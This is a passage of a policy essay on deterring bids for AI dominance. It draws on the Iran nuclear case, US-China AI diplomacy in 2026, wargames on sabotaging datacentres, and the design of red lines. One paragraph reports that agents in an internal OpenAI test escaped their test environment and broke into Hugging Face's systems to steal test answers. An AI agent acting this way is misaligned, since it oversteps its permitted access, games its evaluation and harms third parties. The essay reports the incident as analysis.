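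Before the attack, the serious dispute was about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, not how much uranium it had. In March the US director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building one. Israel said it had evidence of secret work on a weapon, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said he had no proof of a systematic effort. Good measurements could show how quickly Iran might make a bomb, but not whether it intended to.

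The attack also ended the measurements. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and though it later let inspectors into undamaged sites, it kept them out of the bombed ones. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such highly enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency has had to rely on satellite images instead. These showed vehicles at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, but not what the vehicles were doing there.

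Talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026 ended without a deal, and soon afterwards the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Both named destroying Iran's nuclear programme as a key objective, the Financial Express reported in *Where is Iran's enriched uranium*. Yet the IAEA's September report still gave Iran's enriched uranium stockpile as of 13 June 2025. The agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

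Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, and Iran raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*.

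It is too early to say whether the decision to strike was right. The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and as of December 2026 Iran is not known to have built a bomb. The attacks probably delayed any Iranian bomb considerably, but Iran's rivals can no longer calculate by how much, and they would now find it harder to notice if Iran rushed to build one.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

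Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison supports them on one important point, because the United States and Israel attacked without waiting for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. It would therefore be rash to assume that governments will wait for certainty before acting against an AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead towards inspections. The 2015 Iran deal offers some evidence for this, since Iran signed it under the threat of attack as well as sanctions. The later strikes moved Iran away from inspections. Their word "ongoing" also fits, because one campaign of strikes didn't resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

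The line for Iran relied on features that AI has only in part or not at all, which is the main difficulty with the comparison.

| Feature of the Iranian case | Does AI have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A material that outsiders can measure | In part | Chips can be counted, but not the algorithms and data that make them useful |
| A known amount that is enough | No | Nobody knows how many chips a recursion needs, and better methods reduce the number |
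| Different grades for civilian and military use | No | One model can write commercial software and design weapons |
| Inspectors with a legal right of access | No | No treaty gives a rival's inspectors access to AI laboratories |
| Known facilities | In part | Large datacentres are visible, but smaller ones may not be |
| A breakout time that both sides can estimate | No | Forecasts of a recursion range from days to years |
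| An unmistakable final event | No | A laboratory can build and use a new model in secret |

Chips are the closest counterpart to uranium, but the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends on physics and was much the same in 2025 as in 2012. A limit set in kilograms therefore doesn't become outdated the way a compute limit does. Breakout time also can't be calculated for AI, because nobody can say how much research remains, and the research speeds up as it succeeds.

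An AI project is in some ways easier to stop than Iran's nuclear programme was. Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is inside a mountain, while most large datacentres are above ground and depend on chips from a few suppliers. But developers can copy a trained model, unlike a stock of uranium, so an attack on a datacentre might destroy years' worth of computing power and still leave the state with everything it had learned.

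The largest difference may be that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, and neither did China when Kennedy considered using an anonymous aeroplane. China did have the bomb by August 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened its nuclear sites during fighting on their border but did not attack them. The United States and China would each be threatening a nuclear power, so Israel and the United States being willing to bomb Iran is weak evidence that the United States or China would bomb the other's datacentres. The earlier cases are better evidence that they would use covert sabotage, which Israel used against both Iraq and Iran for years before it sent aircraft.

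## Do governments treat anything happening now as such a bid?

As of December 2026, no government appears to have declared that it would attack a rival's AI project. In an April 2025 essay for MIRI, Abecassis asked why nobody was yet making such threats or carrying out sabotage beyond export controls. There still appears to be no public evidence of such sabotage, but successful covert sabotage might not leave any. The bluntest calls for force have come from private writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in Time in 2023 that the members of an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

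Governments have nevertheless said a good deal that a nervous rival could take for the announcement of a bid, particularly in Washington.

### American talk of winning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. The comparison is very likely to alarm Beijing, because the original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort that gave the United States a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb.

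Other writers expect such a project to provoke threats. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the US government to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary to threaten force, up to nuclear strikes, if that adversary concludes that the project is close to a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China could probably tell from energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity that an American superintelligence project was nearing success. China might then steal the research instead of attacking, in which case the project might not keep the United States ahead.

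The Trump administration's documents are less specific about AGI but put as much emphasis on winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures and quotes the president on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the White House adviser David Sacks justified the plan by saying that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. The plan also promises high-security datacentres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. But it encourages companies to release open-weight models, which would be an odd choice for a government seeking a monopoly.

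In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for training AI on problems such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology. A foreign analyst could worry that a platform that automates science might help to design weapons, but a publicly announced research programme is very different from a secret race to superintelligence.

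President Trump's best-known statement on the subject is "Whoever wins AI wins". According to Common Dreams, he made it after Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. The day after that, he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and datacentres and said that only China was rejoicing over it.

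The president's remarks in mid-September were a poor guide to what he would do by the end of the month. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

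The accord's name is ambiguous because "super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI, and an executive order told federal agencies to use it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence. He meant roughly that it had the best AI companies. As Hendrycks and colleagues use the word, he would have been announcing that the feared event had already happened. If a rival had drawn its red line at "the pursuit of superintelligence", American officials' routine statements about AI would now appear to cross it.

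### Chinese policy and the British call for human control

A 2017 plan from China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about putting the technology to use, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This focus fits Mazarr's finding that Chinese experts think more about using AI widely than about reaching superintelligence first.

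Official Chinese language about the dangers of AI became much stronger in November 2026. Early that month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. Then *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

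The essay is more relevant to the loss-of-control trigger than to the dominance trigger. It suggests that people near the top of the party take seriously a danger that a laboratory in any country, including the United States, could create. It doesn't say what China would do about such a laboratory. After publishing this warning, the party would find it awkward to run an unsupervised recursion of its own, but that might not stop it.

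Britain has come closest to naming an event that would count as such a bid. On 30 November 2026, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Hendrycks suggested almost the same line, but Burnham attached no threat to it. Britain plans to pursue an agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027.

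### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the deal, notes that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

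The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

One incident that summer shows how a misunderstanding might start. Common Dreams reports that during an internal OpenAI test in July, AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had ordered them to. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Chinese intelligence might well have concluded that the United States had begun sabotaging China's AI. A phone call explaining the mistake would have helped a great deal, but only if Beijing believed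 it.

According to Bessent, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In a broader account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions.

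If the agreement is as Bessent described it, it covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit what laboratories build. An American company could then run an intelligence recursion without breaking it. A government could also bomb the other side's datacentres without breaking it, provided that a person gave the order. Before the Washington meeting, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, had called for "hard red lines", including strict containment of models that improve themselves and outside audits before release. It also proposed an early-warning system, and the governments took up a version of that. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its own projects.

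### Reading the other side's intentions

An analyst in Beijing could make a fairly alarming case that the United States is bidding for AI dominance, since it is speeding up its own research while trying to slow China's. The US president says that the winner of the AI race wins everything, and his officials compare their programmes to the Manhattan Project. AI does a large and growing share of the research at American laboratories, which keep their strongest models to themselves. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips.

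The American case against China is weaker because China is behind. An analyst in Washington could point to the 2017 plan, Chinese companies' close ties to the state, and the armed forces' interest in using AI to make decisions faster than an opponent. Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" because attackers use them in cyber operations. His complaint concerns the misuse of models that anyone can download, and it doesn't imply that China is close to a strategic monopoly.

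Commercial motives explain much of what both countries' companies do. Laboratories want customers and investors, and each fears losing them to competitors if it slows down. The Standard mentions the pressure of trillion-dollar share listings. These motives are good evidence against a secret government plan, but they don't show how dangerous a company's own recursion would be.

Before September 2026, Washington could more easily use private ownership as a defence, because a government can plausibly disclaim a project that it neither directs nor fully understands. But the heads of leading American laboratories then publicly asked for a slower pace, and President Trump refused. If a government adopts a project by choosing not to stop it after a clear warning, his refusal moved the United States some way towards adopting the laboratories' projects. The accord signed two weeks later offers some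 restraint, but it also weakens the defence by showing that the White House can get the companies to agree to things.

China's leading laboratories publish models that foreigners can download and study. This suggests that China is not making a bid for AI dominance, since a state seeking sole possession of the most powerful AI would be unlikely to give it away. The evidence could quickly go out of date, because a laboratory can stop publishing at any time and might do so just before a bid. The United States can't rely on the same argument because its best models are closed.

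The small gap between the United States and China is the strongest evidence that neither is close to dominance. Most estimates put China six to nine months behind. American leaders undercut this reassurance by exaggerating their lead, or at least describing it very generously. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), and in September he claimed a lead of a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He may have meant these claims for voters, but Chinese intelligence presumably heard them too.

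In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth gives a reason not to take such talk literally. The United States sees no reason to slow down while it is ahead, and China sees no way to slow down while it is behind, so both would race even if neither wanted to dominate the other. Kluth compares the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver gains by seeming unwilling to swerve. Trump's refusal to slow down might therefore be meant to make China slow down first, and a rival can't easily tell that pose from a real decision to win at any cost.

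The governments' conduct suggests that neither thinks it is facing a bid yet. In the same months that they discussed AI, they worked on lowering tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and planned further summits. A government that expected its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons within a year or two would probably have other priorities. Either government could be hiding such fears while preparing to act on them, but no public evidence points to that.

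### Datacentres hit in the Gulf

Iran's March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are the obvious candidate for an attack on a suspected bid for AI dominance. Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026) describes the Bahrain centre, which opened in 2019, as Amazon's regional gateway for cloud computing.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave the war as their reason for the attacks. In a statement quoted in Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, they said the purpose of the Bahrain attack was to identify the datacentres' role in supporting American operations against Iran. On 21 July the Guards claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they called it a response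 to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

So the stated reasons were military support and retaliation. Iran did not accuse Amazon of seeking superintelligence, and regional cloud centres would have been strange targets if it had. The attacks still matter for deterrence by sabotage, because they show that a much weaker state can reach a commercial datacentre with drones and is willing to do so in wartime. They also show a limit to sabotage, since the owner may be able to move the work elsewhere. Newsmax reports that Amazon was considering moving work to its other datacentres. An AI developer with several sites could do the same, though a large training run is harder to move than ordinary cloud services.

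### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Researchers have no real case to study, so they have turned to games. In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments or companies in an invented crisis, and an organiser decides what follows from their choices. Abecassis mentions two in his MIRI essay. One is based on the scenario *AI 2027*. He calls the other Superintelligence Rising, which is apparently the game better known as Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising as a tabletop game with cards and dice that academics have been refining since 2019.

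Abecassis reports that in both exercises, players acting for the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed development without stopping it, and both sides settled into a stable pattern of advancing their own projects while interfering with the other's. He calls this a limited sample. If real governments behaved the same way, sabotage would be a routine part of the race, and the threat of it would deter nobody. Root's mathematical model for RAND, which involved no human players, similarly finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

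*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND built to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. RAND also uses it to study how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its results so far as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, so for now the game provides ideas to test rather than a measurement of how governments behave.

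Another RAND exercise is closer to a test of whether officials would recognise a bid. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants advised the US president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after crossing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

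The participants disagreed about what the declaration meant, although it was about as clear as a rival could make it. They had to judge whether the technical claims behind the 12-month timetable were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. As in the earlier calculation, the response depended heavily on the loss they expected.

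RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* looks at sabotage from the victim's side. In seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, players, including former federal officials, faced a Chinese campaign that stirred up public anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time for it to be useful. Such delays would make sabotage more tempting, because a government that expects its victim to hesitate also expects to face milder consequences.

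None of this can show what Washington or Beijing would actually do. The samples are very small, so something that happens in none of six independent runs could still have a true frequency as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The players also know that nobody will die. And when American participants imagine how Chinese leaders think, the results may mostly reflect American thinking.

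The way organisers set up a wargame can affect the outcome more than the players' choices do. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with AI models playing both sides. The models avoided war in the first version, and again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the experimenters gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The experimenters ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure what caused the change. But telling players at the start of a game that they are in a race for AGI may determine much of the result.

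Booth and Reddie (2026) explain in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* why games are still useful. If one country threatens another and no attack follows, an outsider can't tell whether the threat worked or the other country never planned to attack. In a game, researchers can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change course. To test MAIM this way, researchers would need to run the same race many times, include the threat of sabotage in only half of the runs, and compare how often players began a recursion.

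## Should the line be exact, vague or absent?

A government considering whether to threaten sabotage has three options. It could announce an exact limit, such as a number of chips. It could warn that it won't tolerate a bid for dominance, and let its rival guess what counts as one. Or it could make no threat and prepare to live with the rival's success.

### Exact lines

A developer that knows exactly where the line is can stay on the permitted side and expect its rival to leave it alone. Without that expectation, it has little reason to hold back. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller notes that explicit red lines can also make a threat more credible, but that an opponent may then go right up to the line in safety, when a less precise threat might have kept it well away. He is writing about threats to retaliate for attacks on AI projects, but the point applies equally to threats against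 the projects themselves. For example, if training runs of 10^26 operations or more were banned, a developer could still carry out a run of 9.9 × 10^25.

States with nuclear ambitions have often worked around red lines. Altman and Miller examine the weaknesses in each possible nonproliferation red line that a state can exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. Iran, for example, kept its stock of 20% enriched uranium gas below Netanyahu's limit while installing thousands more centrifuges. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the line, partly because governments prefer tangible indicators to judgements about a rival's goals. Governments setting a line for AI could easily make the same mistake, because they can count chips much more easily than they can judge a rival's intentions.

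An exact line also constrains the government that draws it. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022), written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, warns that an adversary can ignore a red line. The government must then carry out its threat or visibly fail to. Altman and Powers don't think governments should abandon red lines, but Mueller observes that leaders who value flexibility tend to dislike rigid commitments, and that American and Russian leaders have often declined to honour them in the past decade.

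### Salami slicing

Schelling illustrated salami slicing, or advancing by small steps, with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. Abecassis compares salami slicing to gradual automation.

Delaney worries that the United States could do this with AI by slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden change that would prompt it to intervene. The table follows an imaginary laboratory that, every quarter, adds 25% to its computing power and raises the share of research its AI does alone by five percentage points. The last column gives the maximum research speedup if people still did the rest of the work at their old pace.

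| Quarter | Computing power (start = 1) | Research done by AI alone | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 1.6 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 2.4 | 80% | 5 times |
| 6 | 3.8 | 90% | 10 times |
| 7 | 4.8 | 95% | 20 times |

A rival that compared each quarter only with the previous one would see the same modest step seven times. It would seem to have no more reason to object to the last step than to the first, even though the last step doubles the maximum speedup.

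An exact line is a good defence against gradual advances because it applies to the total, not the latest step. If the line were at 90% automation and the rival could measure automation, the laboratory would have to stop in the sixth quarter, however gradually it got there. It could still stay at 89%, with a maximum speedup of about nine times, and keep adding chips. Setting the line well below the dangerous level would make conduct just beneath it tolerable, but nobody knows what that level is, and an earlier line would catch more ordinary commercial work.

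More seriously, a line that is exact on paper can be vague in practice. A government that chooses "fully autonomous research" as its line will have a vague one even if it wants an exact one, because outsiders can't measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is.

### Vague lines

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. They treat such lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as three ways of influencing what a rival thinks is risky, and they recommend all three. But they accept that a line can be too vague. A rival wouldn't learn much about what to avoid from a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI", for example.

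Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

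This is some evidence for vague lines, though we don't know that any state wanted to black out the United States in peacetime. The threat also hasn't kept rivals well away from the line. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently so that they could disrupt those networks in a future conflict. More importantly, a national blackout is obvious when it happens, so the uncertainty is about how bad an attack must be to provoke nuclear retaliation. With AI, it is also uncertain whether the provocative act has taken place.

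Delaney's example has the same limitation. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do in a NATO country's airspace to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen. That seems right. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that it said had spent 17 seconds in its airspace, while in September 2025 three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes over Estonia and flew home. A line this vague permits a lot of probing, but radar at least shows both sides that an aircraft has crossed the border.

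Hendrycks and Khoja also compare vague red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which influence people's behaviour although no statute defines them exactly. But courts decide what is reasonable and publish their decisions, so the term becomes clearer with each case. The United States and China share no such court. If one of them draws a vague line, it also decides whether the other has crossed it, and can change its mind. An exact line would still leave the decision with the threatening state, but allies and other governments could compare that decision with the published terms.

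They add that tax law is one of the few areas of law without such loose standards, and that it is particularly fragile. This overstates the contrast, since American tax law has some loose standards too, such as allowing businesses to deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses and disallowing schemes that lack economic substance. Tax authorities use exact rules for most cases and a vague one for people who obey the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. A government could usefully combine the two in the same way, by announcing a limit on unsupervised automated research and warning that it would also respond to obvious attempts to get around it.

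A state could also be exact about the forbidden act and vague about its response. NATO's founding treaty takes roughly this approach, treating an armed attack on one member as an attack on all but leaving each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". With AI, a developer would know what to avoid, and the other side wouldn't be committed to a strike it might regret. This seems better than being vague about the act and exact about the response, because a rival has to know where the line is to avoid crossing it, but doesn't have to know the penalty.

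### What a rival does when it has to guess

A vague line should make a cautious rival keep its distance, but it may lead a more ambitious one to provoke a strike that neither side wanted. To illustrate both effects, suppose a developer knows that the line is somewhere between 70% and 100% automation, with every position equally likely, and advances from 70% in steps of five percentage points. The first step has a one in six chance of crossing the line. Each step that doesn't cross it raises the risk of the next, to one in five, then one in four, then one in three.

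If a developer loses 12 units when it is struck, its expected loss from the risk is 2 units for the first step, 2.4 for the second, 3 for the third and 4 for the fourth. A developer that gains 1 unit per step never starts, so it stays at 70%. One that gains 3.5 units per step takes three steps and stops at 85%, with a 50% chance of provoking a strike by then. With an exact line at 85%, both developers would stop just below it and neither would be struck.

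So the vague line restrains the cautious developer more but creates a substantial risk of conflict with the ambitious one. Companies competing for customers and investors are probably more like the ambitious developer.

The example also shows how a vague line weakens, since each unpunished step suggests that the line is further on. Something similar happened in Ukraine. According to an article from Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, so many apparent Russian red lines had been crossed that some Western commentators and President Zelensky concluded that Ukraine's backers could do almost anything without risking escalation. The article calls this conclusion irresponsible because a real line may still lie ahead. If the Chinese or American government let several alarming AI projects pass, its rival could draw the same conclusion.

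*Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from JINSA, an American advocacy institute that takes a hard line on Iran, recommends a "firm but not overly precise red line" against an Iranian bomb. But it says the United States should announce one only alongside a clear record of military action against Iranian provocations. Presumably, a rival will take a vague threat seriously if it has seen similar threats carried out. No government has such a record with AI projects, at least publicly, so the first vague threats would have to work without one.

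Vagueness can also serve governments that are more interested in frightening people than in deterring any particular act. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that manipulators can elicit more fear when nuclear discourse is less precise. A government could likewise use a vague warning about "AI dominance" to extract concessions from a rival over its ordinary technology industry.

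### Ambiguity about weapons

Most formal research on strategic ambiguity is about a weaker state that hides what weapons it has, not a stronger state that hides where its line is. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Some leaders of the big power never want to attack, some always do, and others are opportunists, who would attack a country they knew to be unarmed but would usually leave an armed one alone.

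A simplified version shows why doubt can protect the small power. Suppose an opportunist gains 3 units by attacking an unarmed country and loses 7 by attacking an armed one. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the opportunist thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 30%. A country that keeps this estimate above 30% is safe from the opportunist even without weapons, so it has less reason to build them. If it had to admit inspectors, they would reveal that it was unarmed, and it might decide to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that in some cases both countries are therefore better off without inspections, even though the inspections in their model are nearly free and always accurate.

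The benefit of leaving rivals unsure whether a small power is armed depends on how much weapons cost. If they are very expensive, the small power won't build them anyway, and if they are cheap, it probably will. The uncertainty also leads some opportunists to attack a target that turns out to be armed.

The model therefore doesn't directly support vague red lines, but it raises a difficulty for the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will follow. If inspectors showed that China was much further behind than the United States had thought, China might race harder to catch up, unless it trusted the United States not to exploit its weakness. The alternative, keeping a rival guessing, is riskier with AI than with finished weapons, because a rival that thinks a project has nearly succeeded may sabotage it first. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state partway through a weapons programme may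 similarly be vulnerable to attack, but they leave that case to future work.

### Showing the line by escalating

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if all other communication fails, early escalations still signal to a rival that it has misjudged the line and crossed it. Delaney similarly expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where the line was and leave time to negotiate before a war.

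This works only if the victim understands the message, which means noticing that its project was sabotaged, identifying who did it, and working out which of its own actions provoked the attack. If it has a 60% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of then identifying the culprit, and a 50% chance of then picking out the right action, it will understand the message about one time in five.

Even the first of these is harder than it sounds, because large training runs fail all the time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A few more caused by sabotage could easily pass for bad luck. The saboteur may also prefer that, since an operation that stays hidden can continue. Stuxnet showed Iranian operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges, so Iran could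 hardly have learned from it how much enrichment would provoke an attack.

Anonymous sabotage may still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it doesn't show where the line is. A laboratory can't infer a foreign government's red line from what looks like an accident, or even from an attack it blames on criminals.

The saboteur could explain itself privately, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on, but it would then be confessing to an attack. Mueller notes that a state that expects its attack to remain covert is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, which is a large part of why states choose covert attacks. A saboteur that sent a clear message would lose that protection from retaliation. A formal protest or sanctions would usually be a better first step, because they are unmistakable and can't damage the wrong machine.

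A victim that understands the message still receives it only after crossing the line, and may not learn exactly where the line was. If a laboratory doubled its chips, automated more of its research and closed a site to visitors in the same quarter, the victim couldn't tell from an attack which of the three was unacceptable. The saboteur could also escalate gradually, making each operation only slightly worse than the last, until both governments are in a conflict that neither decided to start.

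Gradual escalation is a poor substitute for telling the rival what the line is, though it is better than starting with a missile strike and gives both sides time to reconsider.

### Mazarr's alternative: restraint and resilience

Mazarr would drop the threat altogether. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** Besides promising not to preempt each other's AI progress, the United States and China would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested they meant to subjugate others.
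- **Intelligence.** Each would learn as much as possible about the other's AI, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to tell who was behind an attack.
- **Staying level.** The United States would keep investing in AI and its uses so that it never fell decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would protect its AI industry from a disabling strike, and prepare the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents. This includes better cybersecurity, plans for disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems are down.

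Resilience is the most important of the four. Mazarr wants an equivalent of the Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence and escape retaliation. A government confident that it could retaliate could watch its rival's project without needing to decide whether it was a bid for dominance.

Under the promises, each government would have to judge whether its rival had interfered with its own work, and would no longer need to know whether that rival was running an intelligence recursion. That is easier in one respect, since the evidence is in its own datacentres, but it would still be hard to tell sabotage from a fault. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as interference. Mazarr wants better intelligence, so spying would presumably be allowed, but Beijing might well regard export controls as a form of preemption.

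Mazarr admits that promises alone won't remove the suspicion between the two countries. Root's simplest model shows why such promises might not hold. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Both of Root's states therefore choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would yield the highest economic growth. That result is for a single round, and real governments meet repeatedly and can punish a broken promise later. But a government that expected the current round to settle everything would have little reason to care about later ones.

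### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's proposed AGI Rideout strategy likewise relies on resilience, together with countermeasures to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, to remove the reason for a preventive strike. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops and on keeping its options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the strategy, says Frelinger and Mueller expect that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually and that fast followers may catch up. They propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures quickly, and a national intelligence centre to watch for dangerous military uses of AI. The review argues that these proposals contradict their criticism of MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is approaching AGI. But dangerous military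 uses can be easier to detect than an approach to AGI. A state has to test and deploy a missile defence where satellites can see it, while a recursion can happen inside an ordinary datacentre. The intelligence centre would find cyberweapons harder to detect than missile defences.

The review's best objection is that recursive progress could make the leader's advantage grow faster than anyone could adapt, so that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Whether that happens depends on how long weapons take to build as well as invent. Suppose a rival needs 36 months to deploy a decisive new weapon, and the United States notices after 6 months and needs another 24 to field a countermeasure. The countermeasure is then ready 6 months before the weapon. If automated factories let the rival deploy the weapon in 18 months, the countermeasure is ready a year after it.

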